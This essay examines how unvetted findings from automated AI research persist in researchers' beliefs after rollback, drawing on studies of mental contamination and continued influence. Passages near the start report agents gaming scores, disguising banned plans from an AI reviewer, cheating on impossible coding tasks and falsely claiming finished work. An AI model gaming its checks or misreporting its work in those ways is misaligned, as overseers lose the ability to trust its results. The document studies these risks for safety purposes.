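# Contamination of researchers' beliefs by unvetted AI-generated findings

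## What does rolling back AI research undo, and what does it leave?

AI companies now use AI systems to do AI research, including research on whether new models are safe. The systems' findings include results and conclusions, as well as ideas and ways of framing a problem. Many findings are unvetted when people first read them, meaning they have not yet gone through a check that would probably have caught a serious error. If a system later proves unreliable, the company can delete its files, but the researchers who read them will still remember them and may still believe what they read. This contamination of their beliefs matters because the same researchers choose the next experiments and judge whether a model is safe to release.

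Nobody seems to have described the whole problem in one place. Psychologists have run many experiments in which people learn information and are then told to disregard it, but few of these studied working researchers. Other parts of the argument rest on analogies with courts and laboratories, or on inference alone.

### An automated research programme in 2026

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* defines an AI agent as a system built on a large language model that has a goal and the tools to pursue it. Unlike a chatbot, an agent can plan, run several processes at once and correct its own errors. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a July 2025 expert workshop, describes AI systems as an increasingly integral part of research at the leading AI companies. Some observers expect this to lead to fully automated AI research, while others see AI as one more software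 tool.

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner described one such programme in unusual detail in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They built it at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to do alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. The agents had to retrain small open models to reduce one of ten known faults. These included deception, in which a model under pressure states something it internally represents as false, and sycophancy, in which a model changes its answer to match a user's stated belief.

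In each run, four agents first search the literature and write a shared survey. Five more agents, each running Claude Opus 4.8, then work in parallel on the same fault. Each reads the survey and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, picks a method and writes a "mini-paper" about it before testing it. One AI monitor checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data, and another checks that the code matches the mini-paper. The agent then trains the model for about 30 minutes on a single GPU, and a separate evaluator scores it. The score and a copy of the code are posted to a forum that all five agents can read. The agents repeat this process for up to 48 hours.

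The score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieves. For each benchmark it is

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is a perfect one. The agents try to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. A method that leaves any one of them at or below baseline gets zero overall, so an agent gains nothing by excelling on one test and neglecting the rest.

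The best methods closed 82% of the gap for deception, 96% for reward hacking (in which a model exploits a proxy for its goal instead of doing what the user wants), and only 26% for sycophancy. On all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a further benchmark the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In an early trial closer to commercial practice, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent spent about 60 hours retraining an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The retrained model reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model.

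Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the faults, giving them up to eight hours each. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison somewhat favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after a test and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Perhaps more telling, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

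Humans chose the faults and the benchmarks and wrote the rules. Before admitting a benchmark, they inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand. But they did not check all 1,601 methods the agents produced, which were far more than people could rerun. The mini-papers exist partly so that a person can understand what an agent tried and take it further, so people are meant to read unvetted work.

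A monitor scanned the full record of each of the 1,601 attempts, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed whatever it flagged. This process found cheating in 39 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score; one agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent built training data that copied the benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. Some attempts fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a method that the study reported. However, the 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to evade it.

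It is harder to say how much human involvement is normal elsewhere. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's AI research from end to end, and that humans remained involved even where AI had automated parts of it. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article in a Chinese business and technology outlet, reports that as of September, AI completed 91.3% of Google DeepMind's internal code changes, but only 11.9% of requests to merge a change into the shared code involved fewer than three rounds of human instruction. The other 88.1% still needed a person to set the direction, correct the work or rewrite part of it. Three short remarks are enough to put a change in that larger group, so the figure does not mean that people did 88% of the work. The company's account is also not entirely settled. In late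 November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI's help in building its own successors as a major factor in recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

People usually cite the 88% as reassurance that humans are still in control. It also means that humans are still being exposed to agents' findings, because a person cannot steer an agent's work without learning what it has reported, correct or not. An exposed researcher is anyone who has read, heard of or worked with an unvetted finding, so a programme with close human supervision will have many of them.

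### How flawed findings pass review

Bad findings can get through with or without sabotage by the agents. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that agents with no hidden aims could still produce a convincing but badly mistaken case that a model is safe.

Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success. Others do not, and on some of those human judgement is wrong in a consistent direction. Bowkis and colleagues call these "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". One is deciding what a test of honesty implies about a model's behaviour after release. As an example of consistent error, they cite nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that a luminiferous aether carried light waves, despite the lack of evidence for it.

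Training then makes matters worse, because developers train agents partly on human approval. Agents learn to avoid mistakes that reviewers can spot, but a mistake that reviewers cannot spot earns as much approval as correct work, so training does not remove it. The errors that survive are therefore concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model under test what the test is for.

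A larger volume of research makes the problem worse because it contains more errors in total and leaves reviewers less time for each piece. If agents start to devise their own measures of success, a flaw in one measure will also spread to all the later work that optimises for it.

Lastly, the errors may be shared. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that a new model is not scheming, that is, not covertly pursuing a hidden objective. As an invented example, suppose that a reader starts at even odds, and that each result is twice as likely if the model is not scheming as if it is. Ten independent results would raise the odds against scheming to 1,024 to 1, which leaves about a 0.1% chance of scheming. But if all ten depend on one assumption about how such models work, so that either all of them hold or none do, they are no stronger evidence than a single result. The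 odds are then only 2 to 1 and the chance of scheming is 33%, so a reader who treats the results as independent will be far too confident, even if no individual paper contains a mistake.

This argument is supported by examples, not by a measurement of how often reviewers miss errors. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many of today's errors are relatively easy to catch, but they also report that Claude Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The 2.4% that Chen and colleagues found came from tasks where it was possible to improve the score honestly.

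Chen and colleagues cite the argument and reply that their own programme is comparatively safe because it judges methods by a benchmark rather than a fallible person's opinion. That is a fair defence of the score, but it addresses less well what readers conclude from the score. For example, the programme rejected methods that significantly damaged a model's general abilities, but with its sample sizes, the check could reliably catch only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. The winning methods for all ten faults passed, although they all lowered the score for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The study reports this openly, but a hurried reader will remember that the methods "preserve capability".

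Shared errors are also plausible. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods took the same basic approach, following one earlier paper, and the model that proposed the methods also monitored their code and judged suspected cheating. The findings may still be correct, but 200 agreeing results from such a programme deserve much less confidence than 200 independent ones.

### Rolling back the files

Suppose a finding passes review and other work builds on it before someone discovers that it is unsound. Rolling back the affected files is fairly mechanical, but it requires a provenance record, which logs the model, data and earlier results that each research file came from. The record forms a graph in which each file is a point and an arrow runs from each input to whatever someone made from it. Following the arrows from the suspect file until no new files turn up finds all the files that depend on it,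 directly or indirectly, and no others.

Suppose an agent trains a model on a dataset, and the model receives a score. A second agent sees the score on a forum, extends the first agent's code and gets a higher score. A researcher then writes a summary that cites the second score and an unrelated experiment. If the dataset proves faulty, a rollback removes the model, both scores, the extended code and the summary. The unrelated experiment stays, and the researcher can cite it in a new summary.

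A rollback returns a research programme to an earlier state by discarding work produced after a chosen point. If there is a good graph of which files were derived from which, researchers can choose a single file and discard only the work derived from it. Otherwise, the safe choice is to discard everything produced after a certain date, including sound work.

The programme that Chen and colleagues built already keeps much of what a rollback would need, although they give other reasons for keeping it. Each mini-paper has a permanent identifier, and nobody can alter it once results exist. Approval applies to one exact version of the code, and each result on the forum comes with a copy of that code. Every iteration starts a fresh session, and the agent knows what it has tried only from notes saved in a file. Restoring the notes, forum and survey from an earlier date therefore returns the agent,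 for practical purposes, to its state on that date. Redoing the lost work is cheap. At the study's figure of about $4 per agent-hour, running five agents for 48 hours costs around $960, excluding GPUs.

The arrows are the weak point of selective rollback, because an agent that reads a whole leaderboard before choosing a method may have been influenced by every entry or by none, so a cautious record has to draw an arrow from each. With five agents reading the same forum, the record will soon show almost every result depending on almost every earlier one, and selective rollback becomes rollback by date. The forum does seem to influence the agents' work. When Chen and colleagues removed it from a run on sycophancy, the best score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, though with one run per condition this is only suggestive.

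Quarantine means keeping unvetted files separate so that nothing else can build on them until someone has checked them, which leaves less to delete later. But agents that cannot see each other's unvetted results cannot learn from them either, and the six points lost without the forum give a rough estimate of the size of that loss. A research group in a hurry will be tempted to let the results circulate and rely on being able to delete them.

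### What the rollback leaves

Relying on provenance records is reasonable for files and for agents whose memory is a file, but much less so for people. Researchers don't record which results led to which beliefs, and there is no saved copy of a researcher from before she read those results. She may have dropped a rival hypothesis because of a chart she saw for ten seconds and has long since forgotten. If she designs a new experiment after the rollback, its provenance record will list only clean data and code, and won't show any influence the deleted finding had on her design.

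Researchers' beliefs also directly affect safety assessments. Bowkis and colleagues write that in the early stages of automation, humans still make most of the judgements behind a safety assessment, such as whether the experiments cover enough ground and whether a model has really improved or only learned to score well. They add that the assessment may even be implicit, made through surveys of research staff. Such a survey records what staff believe at the time, so deleting the AI-generated files beforehand may not change their answers.

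In a hypothetical case, a safety team at an AI company has its AI agents study a training method that might reduce deception in models. The agents produce 400 results suggesting that it does. The team's researchers read the summaries, discuss the charts and begin to plan around the method. Then the company decides that the agents are unreliable. Some of the results are wrong, but nobody knows which ones, and rerunning them all would take longer than starting again. So the team deletes the results and every file that depends on them.

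The team has lost its reason for thinking that the method works, but nobody has shown that it fails. Each researcher should therefore return to roughly the view she held before the first result arrived. (If there were independent grounds for thinking the agents right more often than not, the results would still count as weak evidence.) Suppose one researcher gave the method a 30% chance of working, and the 400 results raised this to 80%. After the deletion she puts it at 55%, which is still 25 percentage points above her original estimate. Those 25 points are her residual belief, the part of a change in belief that remains after the finding behind it is withdrawn. She can calculate this only if she wrote down the 30% beforehand, and she probably did not.

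## How do AI-generated findings become a researcher's own beliefs?

The researcher who stopped at 55% was trying to remove the effect of 400 results from her opinion. Psychologists have studied why this is hard. They call the problem mental contamination, a term from a 1994 paper by Wilson and Brekke for an unwanted judgement, emotion or action that results from mental processing a person is unaware of or cannot control.

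*Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem* (Wilson, Centerbar and Brekke, 2002) gives the example of Ms Green, a law firm partner who interviews a young African-American lawyer. She finds him arrogant and argues against hiring him, then wonders whether his race affected her opinion. She cannot tell by introspection, because she knows what her impression is but not how she formed it.

According to Wilson and Brekke's model, as Kenyon and Beaulac (2014) summarise it in *Critical Thinking Education and Debiasing*, a person can correct a judgement like this only if she notices the unwanted influence, wants to remove it, knows its direction and size, and has enough control and mental capacity to make the adjustment. The researcher with the 400 results wants to correct her estimate and knows the direction, since the results favoured the method, but she doesn't know the size. She should subtract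 50 points, but she has no record of her original estimate, so she has to guess. If she guesses 25 points, she stops at 55%. If she guesses 65, she falls to 15% and is now too sceptical about a method that nobody has shown to fail.

Stopping at 55% is undercorrection and falling to 15% is overcorrection, and both happen in experiments. Khan, Dang and Mack (2014) note in *The Influence of Instructions to Correct for Bias on Social Judgments* that people tend to know the direction of a bias but not always its size. They had 130 female students read one of two versions of a conversation between a man and a woman with mediocre grades. In one version he is plainly rude, and in the other he asks whether she has thought about getting a tutor. Students with traditional views about gender judged the ambiguous tutor remark more favourably than egalitarian students did. But when the researchers asked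 students to look out for bias and adjust for it, the pattern reversed. In Wilson and Brekke's survey of earlier experiments, quoted in Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010), awareness of a bias sometimes removed it, sometimes led people to adjust too little or too much, and sometimes made no difference.

Even noticing one's own bias is hard. Kenyon and Beaulac describe a "bias blind spot", in which someone can accept that she is generally prone to a bias but believe, each time she considers it, that she is not showing it now. Asking herself whether she is being fair may only make her more convinced that she is.

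Unlike Ms Green, who presumably never wanted race to affect her decision, a researcher wants results to change her mind, as her job requires. While a research programme looks sound, she has no reason to resist its findings or track how much they have changed her beliefs. Their influence becomes unwanted only when the programme loses credibility, and by then she may no longer have the information she needs to correct for it.

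### Learning an AI's errors

A person can pick up an AI's mistakes without accepting a general claim, just by seeing how it classifies one case after another. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) provided early evidence of this. Participants were asked to diagnose an invented disease from images of supposed tissue samples, made up of 2,500 dark and light cells. The rule was easy. For half of the participants, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones and negative if it had more light cells. The other half learned the reverse.

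Some participants also saw a "positive" or "negative" label above each image, supposedly from an AI. The label was correct for 50 of the 60 samples. It was wrong for all ten samples in which (under the first version of the rule) 40% of the cells were dark and 60% light. None of these ten appeared in the first ten trials, so that participants had time to start trusting the labels.

In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those who saw the labels misclassified 2.2 of the ten critical samples on average, compared with 0.7 for those who worked alone. This shows only that people follow bad advice while they have it. The second experiment, with 199 people recruited online, added 25 samples that everyone classified without the AI. On the critical samples, the error rates were as follows:

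| | AI on | AI off |
|---|---|---|
| Group that had the AI's labels at first | 35% | 18% |
| Group that always worked alone | 6% | 5% |

The gap between the groups shrank from 29 percentage points to 13 after the AI was removed, so nearly half of the AI's effect remained, at least for the next 25 images.

Five of the last 25 images were of a new kind, with equal numbers of dark and light cells and so no correct answer. People who had seen the AI's labels classified an average of 2.9 of these five in the direction of its earlier error, compared with 2.2 for the others. Vicente and Matute suggest that the errors may have lasted because participants needed time to start looking carefully again, or because they had learned a new criterion from the AI. The results for the evenly split images favour the second explanation, because careless looking alone would not push the answers in the AI's direction.

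When asked afterwards, 58% of the assisted group said they had noticed errors in the AI's advice, but this figure alone does not show whether the same people later repeated them. Individual results varied so much that a minority of participants probably made most of the errors. Vicente and Matute switched the AI off rather than discrediting it, so participants had no particular reason to try to unlearn anything.

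Forming an opinion before looking at the AI's would be a sensible precaution. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested something close to this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network they trained on those answers exaggerated the bias and classified 65% of new sets as more sad.

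Another 50 people judged 150 sets of faces alone and then 300 with the network. For each of those 300, they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could then change theirs. When the network's answer differed from theirs, they switched about a third of the time. They also learned the network's bias and applied it to new sets before seeing its answer. The share of sets they initially called more sad rose from 49.9% when they worked alone to 56.3% during the sessions with the network, and to 61.4% in the final block.

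People who saw other humans' answers instead of the network's showed no such change. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the human partners were also less biased than the network, choosing "more sad" about 55% of the time.

Glickman and Sharot also tested whether people can tell how much an AI has influenced them. They had 120 participants estimate what percentage of dots in a cloud were moving right, working with an accurate algorithm, one that overestimated by about 25 points, and one that made large random errors. Participants again gave their own estimates first. With the biased algorithm, their average overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points, and it reached 5.0 in a follow-up with 50 people who worked only with that algorithm.

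The participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two had influenced them equally. If researchers make the same mistake, they will underestimate how much influence from biased AI findings they need to remove.

The experiment is also a reason not to avoid AI findings altogether. Working with the accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, again on estimates they made before seeing the algorithm's. People seem to learn from good and bad systems in the same way, and Glickman and Sharot point out that learning from a system that appears better than you can be rational. They did not test how long either effect lasts.

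A reviewer who writes down her verdict before reading an agent's result therefore prevents that result from influencing the verdict, but the previous fifty results she read can still influence it.

### Writing with an AI

Researchers also use AI to write. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes a study in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those whose writing assistant was biased towards one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

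Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up with two experiments involving 2,582 participants in total, published in Science Advances in March 2026 as *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*. Dolan (2026) describes the experiments in some detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote without help. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the experimenters had set up to favour testing, and could accept them by pressing the tab key. A third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing, to check whether any change of opinion came simply from learning new arguments.

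On a five-point scale, the people who wrote with the biased suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote alone. The suggestions also had more effect than the list. Even the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested text shifted, so the effect does not depend on letting the AI write the essay.

A weakness of this design is that it compares different people's opinions after they had written. The second experiment therefore measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Some received biased suggestions from GPT-4 while writing, and their opinions moved from their earlier positions towards the AI's, while the control group's opinions did not move.

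Few of the people who saw biased suggestions realised that the AI had influenced them. Most called it reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had affected their thinking or their arguments. Mor Naaman, one of the paper's authors, calls this influence "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

The experiments do not establish why people's opinions shift. Williams-Ceci suggests that people may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or recall the AI's arguments more easily. If either of the first two explanations is right, a researcher who drafts a summary of an agent's results with the agent's help may be more exposed than a colleague who only reads the summary. But the study measured opinions only shortly after the writing task, and it concerned political and social questions,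 on which people may change their minds more easily than on whether an experiment worked.

### From lay people to experts

Nearly everyone in these experiments was a student or someone who takes part in online studies. They did short, unfamiliar tasks with little at stake; in Glickman and Sharot's main experiments, the bonus for good performance was at most £2. Researchers know their subject, have more time and have professional reasons to look for mistakes, so they may be harder to influence. But they may also read the same agents' work for months, and they can't check most of it by something as simple as counting cells. The experiments give good reason to think these kinds of influence exist, but we can't estimate from them how large the effects would be in a research team.

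Expertise probably does not protect people completely. Vicente and Matute cite an earlier study by Adam and colleagues, in which biased advice from an algorithm strongly influenced how both experts and non-experts responded to mental health emergencies. However, the study covers decisions people make while they have the advice, and doesn't show what they believe once they no longer have it.

Some evidence that experts learn lasting ideas from an AI, or at least ideas they can use for themselves, comes from chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach grandmasters new ideas from AlphaZero, a program that became far stronger than any human by playing against itself, without learning from human games. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps to solve a task, and assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in the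 network's internal activations. For each one, they searched for the vector *v* with the smallest L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of its components,

min ‖*v*‖₁,

subject to constraints that define the concept. Keeping this sum small tends to leave most components at zero, so the result contains little irrelevant information.

They then kept only the concepts that another AI agent could learn and use, and that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games. They turned these concepts into chess positions. In one position, most players would capture on h5 with a rook and continue attacking on the kingside, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board.

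Four top grandmasters tried to solve chess positions, then studied the moves AlphaZero chose in them. Afterwards, all four were better at finding the moves AlphaZero would play, and their comments showed they understood the plans behind those moves. The study shows that leading experts can adopt an AI's ideas, but with only four players and a before-and-after comparison, it doesn't show how often they would do so at work.

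The grandmasters were presumably right to learn these ideas, since AlphaZero is the better player. A grandmaster who adopted a bad idea would soon start losing games. Schut and colleagues note that the truth is much easier to establish in chess than at the frontiers of science or medicine. A safety researcher who adopts a bad concept may get no such correction.

### Framings

A concept may affect which possibilities a researcher considers even if it comes with no claim that she could later reject. In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied what happens to people's ideas when they lose access to an AI. They gave 61 students creative tasks for a week, such as listing unusual uses for an everyday object. Everyone worked alone on the first and last days. On the five days in between, 31 students used ChatGPT and the other 30 continued alone.

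ChatGPT considerably improved the students' ideas. On the sixth day, raters gave the students who used it an average novelty score of 39.8, compared with 14.8 for the others. The next day, when nobody used ChatGPT, the students who had used it scored 17.6 and the others 13.0, a difference that was no longer statistically significant. Liu and colleagues report no significant advantage after 30 days either, although one of their tables suggests a small one for novelty.

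The students who had used ChatGPT seem to have lost the benefit of the tool but continued to think more alike. Liu and colleagues converted each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and measured how closely the vectors pointed in the same direction, with a higher number meaning more similar answers. At the start, the average similarity was 0.35 in the ChatGPT group and 0.36 in the control group. A month later, when nobody was using ChatGPT, it was 0.39 in the ChatGPT group and 0.33 in the control group.

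This is one small study, and its final comparison used a single task about uses for a sponge. Similar ideas may also be right. But if a research team's ideas converge in the same way after months of working with the same agents, its members will tend to overlook the same things, and their agreement will be weaker evidence than it appears.

A framing can do more damage when it determines what researchers measure. For example, Chen and colleagues used a definition of deception in which a model states something it internally represents as false. This definition is reasonable, but it leaves out a model that misleads a user by saying only true things and omitting the important one.

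Suppose a model lies in 10 of 100 conversations and misleads by omission in another 30. After training, it lies in only 2 and still misleads by omission in 30. Under a narrow definition that counts only lies, deception has fallen by 80%, but the number of misleading conversations has fallen by only 20%, from 40 to 32. Now suppose the narrow definition came from AI agents that turn out to be unreliable, and the team deletes their results. A researcher who has come to think of deception as only lying may rerun the experiment with clean data and her own code, and find an 80% reduction again. She will regard this as independent confirmation, even though she used the agents' definition.

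A definition that comes from an AI agent can be harder to withdraw than a claim such as "this method reduces deception by 80%". Someone who withdraws the claim can say which sentence to stop believing, but a definition isn't true or false in the same way. Once a researcher has used it for a few weeks, it may feel like part of the question rather than something an agent told her.

*Sources of Mental Contamination* (2000) offers a possible explanation. It proposes that people detect contamination by tracking where their thoughts come from, and that they are more likely to miss it when the contaminating source resembles the one they mean to rely on. Once a researcher reasons with a borrowed definition, it is about as similar to her own thinking as it could be. The definition also fails another of Wilson and Brekke's conditions, because there is no obvious number of percentage points to subtract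 to correct for it. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation with measures of deception, so it remains an inference.

### Exposure at second hand

A finding can also reach people who have never opened the file. Glickman and Sharot note that someone might see an AI's output without using the AI, for example in a colleague's presentation, and one of their experiments comes close to this. They used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to produce pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the pictures showed white men. Participants then looked at these pictures, three at a time, for a second and a half.

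Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, both before and after briefly viewing AI-generated images. They picked the white man 32% of the time before and 38% of the time after. A control group that viewed abstract patterns instead showed no significant change. The participants had not generated the images themselves, and they saw each one for less time than most people spend on a slide.

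In a talk, the speaker may not mention that a result came from an AI. Glickman and Sharot's experiment with the faces suggests that this omission could weaken the AI's influence without eliminating it. When they told participants that the network's answers came from another person, the participants still became more biased, calling 55.3% of the sets more sad in the final block, compared with 61.4% when they knew that the answers came from an AI. A respected colleague's endorsement might well strengthen the influence again, but the experiment did not test that.

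Ideas from an AI can also survive being passed from person to person several times. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025), successive generations of players learned a task from demonstrations by earlier players. In some populations, the best strategy originally came from an AI. The experimenters asked every player to describe their approach in writing, but did not show these descriptions to the next generation. About 30% to 50% of the players in each generation of those populations described the AI's strategy, which they had worked out from watching others. In the populations without an AI, almost nobody described it, apart from one group that discovered it independently. The strategy was a good one, and the experiment does not show that a bad strategy would spread as well.

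In a laboratory, the chain might be quite short. Suppose that three researchers read the agents' 400 results and one of them presents the main conclusion to twenty colleagues. One of the twenty mentions it over lunch to someone on another team, who then drops a competing experiment. A log of who opened the files will list only the three researchers. The person on the other team has heard that "the method seems to work", but doesn't know that this came from the agents' results. If the company later announces that it has withdrawn those results, she may not realise that this affects something she believes.

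## Does a belief disappear when the finding behind it is withdrawn?

The belief usually weakens, but some of it remains. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s by giving people false information, telling them it is false, and then measuring what they still think. They call the remaining effect "continued influence".

### Suicide notes and a warehouse fire

*Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) describes two early experiments in which students tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of their sensitivity to other people. The experimenters told some students that they had got 24 out of 25 right, and others that they had got only ten. Both scores were fictitious, and the experimenters later explained this carefully. The students accepted the explanation, but those given the high score still rated their ability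 more highly, and expected more success in future, than those given the low score.

The first experiment involved 60 high school students. The second, with 144 undergraduates, added observers who watched a student take the test and overheard the explanation afterwards. The observers also kept much of their first impression of the student's ability, so a wish to think well of oneself cannot fully explain why impressions persist. A longer debriefing, which described how impressions can persist after the evidence for them is discredited, generally removed the students' mistaken beliefs about themselves.

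*Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) studied a belief that is more like a research result than a belief about one's own talent is. Participants read two case histories suggesting either that risk-takers make better firefighters or that they make worse ones. Many kept the theory after learning that the experimenters had invented both cases. The results also suggest that thinking up a causal explanation for the link helped the theory survive, and researchers think up such explanations for any surprising result they take seriously.

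The best-known experiments on continued influence use a story about a warehouse fire. *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994) set the standard version, in which students read a series of short messages from the investigation. They first read that a storage closet near a short circuit contained cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders, and later that the closet had actually been empty. A control group read from the start that it was empty. Everyone then answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions. The two groups remembered the story about equally well, but the students who had read about the paint and gas mentioned them much more often.

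Correcting the error immediately did not help. Johnson and Seifert (1992) tested this with 64 students in *Memory and Discredited Information*, placing the correction either directly after the false report or seven messages later. They counted how often each student mentioned the paint or gas without adding that there was none. The control group averaged 1.0 mentions, compared with 2.7 for students who got the late correction and 3.5 for those who got the immediate one, though the difference between the two corrected groups was not significant. Over 90% of the corrected students remembered the correction.

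Continued influence has held up since then, though it seems weaker than it first appeared. *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) repeated the 1994 experiment online with 44 French speakers, who divided 60 points among possible explanations of the fire. Those who had read the false report and its correction gave 21.7 points to explanations involving the paint and gas, and the control group gave 15.8. The false report therefore accounts for only about 6 of the 21.7 points, because people who never saw it also found those explanations fairly plausible.

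The difference was 0.69 standard deviations in the replication, compared with 1.52 in the original. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read the false report would rely on it more about 69% of the time in the replication and about 86% of the time in the original. Laurent and colleagues also describe two earlier attempts by other researchers that found no difference, although the control group's messages in those attempts also mentioned the paint and gas.

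### How much remains on average

*A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. On average, misinformation still had a small effect after it was corrected, with a correlation of 0.05 (p = 0.045), or about a tenth of a standard deviation. If one person who had seen the misinformation and one who had not were picked at random, the first would be the more misled about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

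This small average may understate the risk to companies. Corrections were less effective when the misinformation came from a credible source, when people had seen it several times, and when time had passed before the correction. All three conditions apply to a researcher who spends months reading 400 results from agents that her company trusts. The average itself may also be unreliable. Simmons (2025) points out in *Meaningless Means #4* that meta-analyses almost always include badly designed studies.

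The measured effect of correcting false scientific claims depends on what researchers choose to average. In 2023, Chan and Albarracin published a meta-analysis that put the average effect of debunking such claims at 0.11 standard deviations, which was not significantly different from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this figure combined two quantities. The first is how far a belief falls when people read the correction, which the meta-analysis counted as positive. The second is how far the belief remains above its original level, or above the level in people who never saw the claim, which the meta-analysis counted as negative.

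The researcher from the earlier example, who went from 30% to 80% and back to 55%, would score zero on this combined measure, even though the withdrawal partly worked. It removed 25 of the 50 points that the finding had added. In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defend their use of the combined measure as a test of whether a correction eliminates a misconception, and give the average fall on its own as 0.39 standard deviations.

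Chan and Albarracin also found signs of publication bias in both directions. Researchers who study corrections seem less likely to publish results where the correction fails, and researchers who study persistence seem less likely to publish results where little persists. Each group of studies therefore probably exaggerates the effect it studies. Only 28% of the experiments measured both effects.

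Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour. Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, waited longer. They showed people mock social media posts that accused fictional politicians of misconduct, sometimes followed by a factual refutation. In the second of their two experiments, with 517 people, candidates who had been accused and then cleared still received lower ratings than candidates who had never been accused. The gap was 0.50 standard deviations immediately afterwards, 0.27 after about half an hour, and still 0.27 two days later among the roughly 400 people who returned.

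Retracted claims do not always keep influencing people. Cohen and colleagues cite one set of experiments in which a retraction completely removed the effect of an accusation, and another in which people seemed to overcorrect. But the two-day result makes it harder to argue that continued influence is only confusion that passes once people have had time to think.

### Why the influence continues

One explanation is that a person draws conclusions from a piece of information, later rejects the information, and fails to find and remove all the conclusions. If so, an immediate correction should help a great deal, because it leaves little time to draw any. The 1992 experiment is evidence that this explanation is incomplete. Johnson and Seifert concluded that students must also have used the false report after reading the correction, either to make sense of later messages or to answer the questions.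 However, they did not check directly whether the students had drawn any conclusions in the moment between the two messages.

Why would anyone use information she knows is wrong? In Johnson and Seifert (1993), *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, the proposed answer is that the correction leaves a gap in the story. The fire was fierce, with explosions and toxic fumes. Paint and gas explain all of this, and an empty closet explains none of it. To test the idea, they gave some of their 81 students another explanation along with the correction, in the form of petrol-soaked rags found in suspicious circumstances. The average numbers per student were as follows:

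| What the students read | Answers that relied on the paint and gas | Direct mentions of paint or gas |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, no correction | 4.32 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then an empty closet | 4.14 | 3.71 |
| Paint and gas, then an empty closet and signs of arson | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Signs of arson only | 2.10 | 0.29 |

Telling students only that the closet was empty made almost no difference to their answers. When they also had another explanation for the fire, they relied on the paint and gas much less, though they still mentioned them about as often. In a companion experiment, some students read that a shop across the street sold these products. Most remembered this but rarely used it to explain the fire, so remembering the paint and gas was not enough to make students blame them for the fire.

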